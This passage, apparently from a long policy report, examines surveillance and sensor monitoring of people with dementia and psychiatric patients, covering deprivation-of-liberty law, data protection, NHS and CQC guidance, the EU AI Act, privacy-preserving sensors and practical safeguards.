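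There are good reasons for the change. Assessments are intrusive, and a system with over 300,000 referrals a year will struggle to give proper attention to the residents who are desperate to leave. The court also wanted the views of people with impaired capacity to count for more. It acknowledged the worry behind Cheshire West, that vulnerable people get regular independent reviews only if the law treats them as detained, but did not think this justified stretching the definition of detention.

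Disability charities were alarmed, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) discusses the ruling in terms of arbitrary power and suggests that it arguably permits violations of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention without law. Pettit's theory of domination supports a similar objection, because being content can now deprive a resident of the review that would have checked how her carers used their power over her.

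Monitoring makes this worse in one respect, because people cannot object to something they don't know about. A resident who objects to a locked door may bang on it, but one who has forgotten the sensor on her wall will seem content with it.

In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care warns staff against hasty assumptions of consent. It says that compliance is not the same as consent, and that sedatives, fear of the consequences or a wish not to be a burden may hide what someone feels. Trying to leave or pushing carers away counts as a possible objection. Doubtful cases should still go to the local authority or the court. The department promised further interim guidance with practical case studies.

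Suppose the retired baker from the earlier example wears a tracker, walks every night and seems pleased with the arrangement. Under the new approach, he is probably not deprived of his liberty, even if he lacks the capacity to decide where to live. He may well be if staff turn him back at the gate every night and he argues each time. The tracker's log could help him by recording 30 attempts to leave in a month, but staff would have to treat those attempts as objections, and they often treat them as "wandering" instead.

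### What happened to people under cameras

Judges have begun to apply the ruling to people under video monitoring. In June 2026 Judge Burrows heard the case of a severely disabled woman in her twenties who lived in an annex to her parents' home. Kitzinger (2026), in *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI*, reports the hearing from notes taken as an observer. ("AGNI" is lawyers' shorthand for the Supreme Court case.)

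The woman had several epileptic seizures a day and carers around the clock. Her family had installed the cameras, and at night a carer in another room watched her on an iPad. The parents had disconnected a bathroom camera that neither the local authority nor her lawyer thought was in her interests. The parents first said the lounge camera was for monitoring incidents with staff, such as unexplained bruises, but later said it was for training staff and showing her seizures to doctors.

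That is a fairly benign form of function creep. The case manager at first thought the cameras were not the least restrictive option, but changed her mind after seeing that ordinary carers struggled to spot the seizures. The judge found the remaining cameras necessary and proportionate under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. He pointed out that the alternative at night was a carer sitting in the bedroom staring at her.

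He also found, with evident reluctance, that she was not deprived of her liberty. Her lawyer had argued for this finding because she was too disabled to have any liberty to lose, an idea the judge called "deeply philosophically difficult". He still wanted at least one later review, because her privacy was "hugely interfered with".

The same judge reached a similar result for AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability. A case note, *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*, lists CCTV monitoring among his arrangements. He will always need close supervision and sometimes restraint. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), the judge reasoned that the restrictions were for AR's own good, that the placement was relatively normal and that AR took part in activities outside it.

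Burrows did not think AR understood his situation well enough to consent to it, but AR's consent was not needed because he was not confined. The safeguards about consent therefore do not protect a closely monitored person whose placement seems homely enough not to count as confinement.

AR no longer has the automatic reviews that come with Article 5. The council agreed to pay for an independent advocate for 12 months, and the judge saw no need to order a review as well. The advocate seems a reasonable substitute in his case, but the arrangement depended on the council's goodwill. A resident without an advocate or an assertive family may have nobody who asks whether her camera is still necessary.

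People who object have a stronger claim to legal safeguards. *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) quotes a judgment in which another judge, Tindal, set out a spectrum of recent cases, from people happy in a foster home or school to a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit. Only the cases at the objecting end of that spectrum were clear deprivations of liberty. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports that Judge Hilder described a woman known as BW as objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed, and called her "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

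Loomes-Quinn (2026) reports that Hilder has also told applicants to list every restriction a person lives under, specifically including CCTV. This at least makes judges aware of the cameras, but it doesn't help the many residents whose cases will no longer reach a judge.

Whether or not a case applies, the Mental Capacity Act allows staff to restrain someone who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to that harm. Garden Court Chambers' *Impact of AGNI* notes that restraint includes restricting a person's movement even if she does not resist. A carer who brings a resident back from the gate because of an alert therefore needs a reason beyond the alert itself. But someone has to challenge the carer's decision afterwards, and few residents can do that without an advocate or a regular visitor.

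### Data protection

Data protection law in the EU and the UK sets requirements that the liberty rules do not. Anyone who films or tracks an identifiable person must have a legal basis, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. Health data gets extra protection. These rules apply to a bedroom sensor whether or not the resident objects or feels confined.

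In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Gnosjö 200,000 kronor over a camera in the bedroom of a disabled person in supported housing. The authority found that the municipality had no legal basis for the filming and had not carried out the required impact assessment.

The decision did not outlaw bedroom cameras, and most Swedish municipalities still offer digital night supervision. A provider is in a much stronger position if it can explain why a particular person needs a camera, and what else it tried, before installing one rather than after a relative complains.

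The French regulator, the CNIL, was stricter about nursing homes in a 2024 recommendation. It regards cameras in residents' bedrooms as disproportionate in principle, because the bedroom is a resident's private space and other measures can usually keep residents safe. Its main exception is for strong suspicions of mistreatment that the home could not resolve in other ways, and even then filming must be temporary.

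This recommendation matches the evidence on abuse fairly well, but it may be too strict for someone like the woman in the annex, whose seizures ordinary carers could not recognise. It also doesn't impose fines itself, though the CNIL can enforce the underlying law.

Data protection law lets residents ask to see recordings of themselves, a power over monitoring that they otherwise rarely have. A relative with legal authority can also ask on their behalf, and in the UK the home normally has a month to respond. A resident accused of wandering could in principle check the log. But many homes delete footage after a few weeks, so a family that delays may find nothing left. A resident with advanced dementia will not make the request herself, and the relative who could make it for her may have wanted the camera installed.

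The UK Information Commissioner's inquiry into Oxevision may clarify how these rules apply on psychiatric wards. The rules cover little of what happens after an alert. A care home could encrypt its data, delete it on time and assess every risk, and still use its sensors to stop residents getting out of bed.

### Guidance and who has to follow it

In February 2025, NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which sets out eight principles. It is unusually candid for an official document in quoting the unfavourable findings of a review of surveillance technology that NHS England itself had requested.

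The principles say that staff should always seek consent from a patient who has capacity. If she lacks capacity, they should ask an attorney or a court-appointed deputy, or make a recorded best-interests decision if she has neither. If she later regains capacity, they must ask her. Nobody should use the technology as a blanket measure for a whole ward. The care plan should name the device and explain why staff are using it and how she can withdraw consent. She should get a copy of the plan. A hospital should not reuse her data for other purposes without consent or another lawful basis.

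Under the principles, a hospital that wants a product despite thin evidence should test it and commission an independent evaluation before installing it everywhere. Hospitals also should not introduce technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients. This is awkward for Oxevision because much of the saving in the economic models came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. A hospital could reply that the hours go back to other patients. Hospitals are encouraged to free up staff time under the principles, but they should check whether staff then spend that time with patients.

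The service-user network NSUN called the document "vague and disappointing". Its strongest objection is that hospitals have no obligation to follow the principles and face no consequences if they don't. It also objects that patients are left to go to court when their care is unlawful, and that the principles never name Oxevision. It adds that the principles recommend designing services with patients but don't say which patients helped write them. NHS England says that two engagement projects shaped the principles, but this does not identify who took part.

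NSUN is right about enforcement, but the principles still have some value. They restate duties that bind hospitals under human rights and data protection law, and they give a patient's lawyer a list of what the hospital should have done. The Ombudsman's decision on Miss B's complaint shows that an individual can sometimes force a change, but it would be much better if hospitals made these changes before a patient had to complain.

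England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), can apply more pressure because it inspects. It expects an individual care plan or risk assessment for each monitored patient, training for staff and a policy against misuse. It rules out covert surveillance and expects clear signs saying where the cameras are and whom to contact about them. It also says that reducing staffing should not be an objective of the systems. An inspector will find it hard to prove that it was, since a trust can say it bought the cameras for safety and cut the night shift for other reasons.

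This guide covers only mental health wards. A care home with the same camera comes under CQC's more general guidance on surveillance. CQC neither recommends nor forbids CCTV in care homes, but it expects the home to justify using it. Residents may live there for years, so the lack of equally specific guidance is hard to defend. The medicines and devices regulator, not CQC, regulates the parts of these systems that count as medical devices. A CQC inspector can therefore ask whether staff know how to use a pulse-reading camera, but the devices regulator is responsible for whether it reads the pulse correctly.

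In September 2026, Ireland's Mental Health Commission issued a code and the Data Protection Commission issued accompanying guidance. Residential services will have to declare where and why they use CCTV, and review all the technologies they already have (Michael, 2026, *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used*). The review is useful because procurement rules come too late for a ward that bought its cameras five years ago. How much the code achieves will depend on what happens when a service's review finds that it cannot justify a camera.

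### The EU AI Act and emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

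This ban will rarely apply to monitoring, although it sounds made for dementia care. A fall sensor detects movement and does not try to change what the resident does. The ban would be much more likely to cover a talking companion that exploited a lonely man's confusion to sell him things he could not afford. A robot that asks a resident to wait in bed for a carer influences her, but the ban would cover it only if it exploited her condition and was likely to cause serious harm.

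A second ban, which took effect on the same day, prohibits using AI at work or in education to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Unless an exception applies, a care home therefore cannot use AI to judge from camera footage whether a carer looks irritable. The ban does not stop the home from using the same AI on residents, because they live there rather than work there. People with dementia in the German interviews disliked exactly this kind of monitoring, but the Act protects them from it less than it protects their carers.

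The Act still gives residents some protection. It classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A home considering such a system should check which date is in force before relying on the supplier's promises of compliance. The Act also requires whoever uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, though this may be of little use to residents who cannot remember being told.

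Software that detects pain or tiredness does not count as emotion recognition under the Act, because these are physical states. This exclusion makes sense for a resident who can no longer say that her hip hurts. But a grimace might mean pain, fear or anger at a carer, and a supplier that describes its product as a pain detector would avoid the stricter rules on emotion recognition.

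## Practical safeguards and how well they hold

People can misuse even a lawful sensor. A carer may look at a resident out of curiosity, a supplier may lose control of the footage, and a manager may use a fall detector to discipline staff. A family or a ward may keep a device running after the person being monitored has objected. These problems need different safeguards, few of which researchers have tested properly.

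### Sensing less

Suppliers offer blurred video, depth cameras, thermal sensors and radar, often labelled "privacy-preserving", so that there is no detailed picture for a carer to snoop on or a hacker to steal. All of these hide some information, but several can still reveal who a person is or what she is doing.

A recent competition suggests that people can be identified from depth-only images, contrary to Kadem and colleagues' claim that such imaging eliminates visual identification. In *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026) describe how teams tried to recognise people in recordings from overhead depth cameras, using a dataset of 86 people. The best system's first guess was right 98.9% of the time. Another system matched depth recordings to ordinary colour video almost perfectly, so someone with a normal video of a resident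 might be able to identify her in a depth recording. The final test used few people, all walking the same short course, and the median entry for depth scored only 31%. But the best system still matters to a home that relies on depth cameras for anonymity, because a determined person would use it.

Radar reveals less, but it can still be used to identify people. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gait*, trained software to tell 11 volunteers apart by how they sat, lay down, got up and moved about. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The volunteers repeated set movements in one conference room, so the software might do worse in a cluttered bedroom. *HOMER* (2026) notes that earlier radar systems identified people by their walk, in some cases through walls.

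In a single bedroom this makes little difference to the resident, because everyone in the home knows whose room it is. It matters more to carers and visitors, who may assume that a sensor that produces no picture cannot tell them apart.

Sensors that hide a person's face can still reveal private acts. *Activity Recognition Using mm-Wave Radar and Deep Learning* (2026) describes a radar system that follows a person's movements during prayer. Its designers hope it will help older people and beginners. Sidibé and Gersey (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Bathroom Monitoring for Elderly Emergencies Using PIR and LiDAR Sensors*, tested a system that takes no pictures but records when someone enters the bathroom, sits down and leaves. It could detect that a person has collapsed there, but it could also show a daughter how often her mother goes to the toilet, which is what one participant in the American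 sensor trial resented.

Editing recorded video protects privacy less than it seems to. *StablePrivacy* (2026) tests a method that changes a person's whole appearance but keeps their pose, so that other software can still detect what they are doing. The method reduced the share of cases in which gait-recognition software identified people correctly from between 22% and 25% to about 13%. Any method that preserves pose leaves some identifying information in the video, and a blurred clip that clearly shows how someone gets out of bed presumably does too.

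How well thermal sensors protect privacy depends mostly on their resolution. *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026) presents its system as reducing risk, not guaranteeing privacy. Very coarse sensors are safer. *An Intelligent and Privacy-Preserving Digital Twin Model for Aging-in-Place* (2025) uses thermal sensors with 16 or 1,024 pixels in older people's homes. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a face takes up about four pixels at a resolution of 16 by 12, too few for reliable recognition. Such a sensor can show that someone is in the room and roughly where, but it may not reliably distinguish a fall from kneeling.

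Buyers should ask for evidence that a system labelled "privacy-preserving" protects residents' privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 papers on recognising what people do in video while hiding who they are. Only 10% of the papers used a formal definition of privacy, and fewer than 10% tested their method against an attacker who adapts to it. Methods that reduce the person to a stick figure recognised about 85% of actions correctly, while those with mathematical privacy guarantees often fell below 70%. In a fall detector, lower accuracy means missed falls or more false alerts, so a home may reasonably accept a little less privacy for a resident who falls often.

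A device can also send less data. One version of the GPS bracelet discussed in Löbe and Petersen's interviews sent a signal only when the wearer left a set area.

### Off switches, opt-in and review

An opt-in rule, an off switch and an end date all make it harder for relatives or staff to override a person without her noticing.

Berridge's 2024 slides, *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, report an online survey of 825 adults with an average age of 64. For 94% of them, it was very or extremely important to be able to pause a device at home when they wanted privacy. The slides also cover 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Of these, 27 wanted to know if a device was monitoring them, 26 wanted to be able to stop using one that made them uncomfortable, and 25 wanted a pause button. Twenty-one wanted someone to ask them again later in case their feelings had changed, while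 five did not.

There is much less evidence that such controls protect people. Residents in South Australia could turn off their bedroom devices, and the Essex trust now keeps its cameras off until a patient agrees, but neither case shows how free people feel to refuse.

RDaSH, an NHS mental health trust in northern England, uses cameras from LIO, the maker of Oxevision. Its *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, issued in August 2026, has some of the most detailed rules. Staff must explain the system and get explicit consent before switching it on. Senior clinicians must review the decision within 24 hours, and the team then reviews it weekly. If a patient withdraws consent, staff must switch the camera off and agree another way to keep the patient safe, but they keep what it has already recorded.

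If a patient's capacity is in doubt, staff assess whether she can make this particular decision about the camera. If she cannot, they may use it only as far as her best interests require, and they must ask her if she regains capacity. These are good rules, but the one on refusals has a weakness. Staff must respect a refusal "unless concerns arise" about the patient's capacity, and they may be quicker to doubt a patient who refuses than one who agrees. When there is doubt, assessing capacity before asking for her answer would reduce that temptation.

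A pause button also protects private conversations. In an informal survey that Berridge describes, 36 of 41 adult protection investigators in Washington State had worried that their visits might not be private, because they saw or suspected a recording device. A resident needs to be able to report her son for bullying her without his camera recording the conversation.

None of this helps much if she has forgotten that the sensor exists. An end date protects her better, because the device comes off unless someone gives a new reason for keeping it.

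### Deciding before capacity fades

Clara Berridge and colleagues at the University of Washington developed *Let's Talk Tech*, a web tool that a person with early dementia and a relative complete together. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The pair read about location trackers, activity sensors, web cameras and AI companion robots, including the main benefits and risks of each and some alternatives. The person with dementia records which ones she would want and on what conditions. The tool then produces a summary that the pair can change later.

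In a pilot, all 29 pairs, nearly all of them couples, completed all four parts. Of the 24 people with dementia who answered, 20 found the tool helpful. About half the pairs found it uncomfortable, for instance because it raised worries about becoming a burden, but all of them thought it was worth it. One care partner said the conversations made things easier "because then we're not guessing".

Berridge reports that care partners' accuracy about the other person's preferences rose by 30.5%, and Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech*, found that they also felt better prepared to make decisions. But the pilot had no comparison group, and people who have just written down someone's preferences ought to know them better. It also did not test whether relatives still respect those preferences three years later, when a camera would be convenient for them.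 MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention* lists a larger trial, with a target of 240 participants and a final survey after three months. It was due to finish in April 2026, but no results appear to have been published yet.

A recorded preference is more useful if others can find it. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 30 of 32 clinicians said they would want to see their patients' reports, and 25 wanted them in the electronic health record. If a woman could no longer explain her wishes, her doctor could then point out that she had accepted a tracker but ruled out cameras. The distinction matters because individuals' preferences varied considerably from one technology to another in *Let's Talk Tech in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024).

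The tool suits people who do not yet need most of the devices, and some of them found it hard to imagine needing one. It works less well later. One care partner said that in the middle stage her husband could still answer the questions, but only after a lot of rephrasing.

*An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) presents ten cards developed for nursing homes and written in simple Dutch. Each card describes a value, such as security or self-direction, and people choose the three or four that matter most to them in a real case. The researchers used the cards in interviews with 34 people, including nurses, managers, relatives and suppliers. One nurse objected to a card about using technology to prevent falls because she thought it could not prevent them, and the researchers changed the wording.

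The cards seemed to help people explain disagreements, for instance when a family thinks of safety as constant monitoring and staff think of it as dignity. But they were too demanding for residents with moderate to severe dementia, so the researchers asked four residents simpler questions instead. A home that uses the cards could therefore come to understand everyone's views except those of these residents. The study did not test whether the conversations led to different decisions.

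*Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* describes a Swedish randomised trial of a decision aid used in conversations about home care with people who had mild to moderate dementia. A similar trial should be possible for decisions about monitoring, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Limiting who can look

Role-based access gives each worker only the functions their job requires. At RDaSH, staff log in with their own details, and the system signs them out after 15 minutes of inactivity. Each live view lasts at most 15 seconds, and staff should stop looking if the patient is undressed, having sex or praying, unless there is a sign of risk. These controls should prevent a visitor who picks up a tablet from viewing patients, but not a nurse who is authorised to view them.

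On 12 November 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote to more than 200 health leaders about staff who look at medical records without a good reason. According to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), health organisations had sent the ICO over 300 reports of unauthorised access between January and mid-October. Some staff had looked up people they knew. Such staff do not need to break any access rule in the software, because the software cannot distinguish a nurse who opens a record to do her job from one who is being nosy.

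These reports concern medical records, not bedroom cameras. They cover only what organisations noticed and reported, so the true number is probably higher. Prosecution is a weak deterrent, since the ICO has prosecuted only 16 healthcare staff for such offences in ten years. The ICO has asked leaders to confirm that they monitor and audit access well enough to spot suspicious behaviour.

Access logs help detect snooping only if someone reads them. RDaSH's system records who looked and when, and the trust audits its use every month. Someone from outside the ward could also pick a few views at random and ask what each was for. This would take perhaps an hour a month and might deter snooping even if it rarely caught anyone. None of the studies here tested this check.

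Deleting footage quickly limits snooping, leaks and function creep, but it can also destroy evidence of abuse. RDaSH's system permanently deletes clear video after 24 hours unless someone requests it. If a patient takes three days to tell her sister that a nurse hit her, only blurred footage will remain, if any. Care Protect normally keeps recordings for 30 days, and at Muckamore the decisive footage went back months. A fall sensor needs to store very little, but a camera that a home installed because of unexplained bruises should keep its footage for at least as long as bruises usually take to be discovered.

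Outside reviewers can protect residents when a manager prefers not to know about mistreatment. In Care Protect's system, as Farmer describes it, a best-interests decision for a bedroom camera normally requires evidence that less restrictive options are unsuitable and that the resident could not reliably report mistreatment. This keeps cameras away from most people who could speak for themselves. But the care home is the company's customer and legally controls the data. Reviewers can go to the regulator if the home ignores them, although a company that did so often might lose business. Reviewers would be more independent if a regulator or public body paid them. The falling incident counts in Care Protect's own figures cannot show whether the current arrangement works.

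### When the supplier leaks

In March 2021 a hacker exposed many organisations at once by breaking into the systems of Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected security cameras. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras and could watch patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada says there is no evidence that the hacker went beyond some of the cameras of 97 customers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports.

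The US government alleged that Verkada had weak password rules and inadequate encryption, although its privacy policy promised "best-in-class" security tools. The company settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the claims, according to Data Protection Report (2024). The order requires a full security programme, and Verkada says an outside assessor will review it every two years. The $2.95 million penalty Verkada paid was for sending unwanted marketing emails, not for exposing patients.

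A breach at the supplier could have exposed a hospital's video even if the hospital had perfect rules for its own staff. The hospital's best protection would have been to send the supplier less, for example by processing video inside the building and passing on only alerts. It could also have required outside security tests in the contract. Inspections after a breach may prevent another, but they cannot undo the exposure of people strangers have already seen.

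### Limits on the institution

A rule requiring a minimum number of visits stops managers from replacing people with sensors. At RDaSH, in-person checks remain the standard, and nurses who use the camera instead must record why. They must check in person if they cannot see the patient's face or breathing, or if two attempts to measure breathing fail.

These rules matter because the system has limits that its users might not expect. It measures pulse and breathing when a nurse requests it, but it does not send an alert if either becomes abnormal or stops. A family told that "the camera monitors her breathing" would probably assume that it sends one. The illness that Swedish night staff missed on camera is good evidence that a home needs some visits, but it doesn't show how many.

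A ban on using sensor data for discipline protects carers and may make them more honest about mistakes. A complete ban would go too far, because it would also protect a carer filmed hitting someone. A better rule would allow managers to use footage of an individual carer only after a specific allegation of harm, and would let the carer see it first unless this could put a resident at risk. Green and colleagues similarly propose giving carers some control over how others interpret data about their work. A written ban will not reassure staff by itself, as the suspicions at Conifer Gardens showed.

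Homes could also publish how many alerts each sensor raises, what share are false, how long residents wait, and how often staff pause the system. Families could then compare homes, and a manager could no longer blame slow carers for a setting that sends them twenty false alerts a day. The figures should cover whole units, not individuals, and include the longest waits as well as the average. Some homes would still try to improve their figures without improving care, as when carers left one resident so they could switch off another's alert. Occasional checks by an inspector would help.

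Residents and staff should have a say before a home signs a contract. Carers at the Swedish home with 32 flats discovered that if they forgot to check out of a room, its alarm stayed off. A week's trial by night staff might have revealed this fault. At RDaSH, the trust and the supplier hold a board meeting about the system every three months, and a group of clinicians and other users meets monthly. The policy does not mention patients in its description of either meeting. The case for including them rests mainly on fairness and on examples like the check-out fault, because nobody has compared homes that consulted residents with homes that did not.

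### One bedroom sensor, from request to removal

Suppose the 86-year-old woman with moderate dementia who fell beside her bed lay there for an hour before anyone came, and her daughter asks the home for a camera. Subject to local law, the home could handle the request as follows.

| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The daughter describes the problem. Staff first check the lighting, her medicines and what else might have caused the fall. | Evidence: the trial of Action Falls |
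| Choice | The home proposes a radar sensor that reports falls, with no picture or sound. | Judgement: the best results on time spent on the floor came from cameras |
| Asking her | A nurse shows her the sensor on two mornings, without her daughter. If she can decide, her answer is final. If not, a best-interests meeting decides, with an advocate present, and clear resistance counts as a refusal. | Evidence that people with mild dementia can state preferences, judgement for moderate dementia |
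| Terms | Staff may help her up or walk with her to the toilet. They may not send her back to bed just because of an alert. The agreement ends after four weeks. | Judgement |
| Trial run | For two weeks night rounds continue as before, and staff count false alerts. | Evidence that false alerts can overwhelm staff, judgement on the length |
| Access | Two night carers get the alerts. The daughter gets a call after a fall but cannot see the data. Someone from outside the unit checks a sample of the log every month. | Evidence that logins do not stop snooping, judgement that sampling would |
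| Storage | The home deletes the log after 30 days, except for entries about a fall or a complaint. | Judgement |
| Visits | A carer looks in at least twice a night. | Evidence that sensors miss illness, judgement on the number |
| Review | Staff ask her again after two weeks, then monthly, and whenever her health or behaviour changes. | Judgement |
| Removal | The sensor comes off the wall on the end date unless a meeting renews it. Staff tell her, delete the remaining data and agree on a plan for her nights. | Judgement |

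The trial run can show whether the sensor raises too many false alerts, but not whether it catches her falls. At the rate in the earlier example, one and a half falls a year, she has about a 6% chance of falling in any two weeks. A carer should therefore test the sensor by lying down on the floor in several places, including behind the bed, and checking whether the alert arrives.

In the third week the woman hangs a cardigan over the sensor. Radar works through cloth, so the alerts continue and the home has no technical reason to respond. She may be hiding from the sensor or may have mistaken it for a hook. Staff turn the sensor off for the night, look in on her more often, and ask her about the cardigan in the morning. If she covers the sensor again, they remove it.

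Her daughter may rightly object that the woman could lie on the floor for an hour again. If the woman had already broken a hip, a best-interests meeting might reasonably decide to try a bed mat before giving up on sensors altogether, but it would have to ask her about the mat first.
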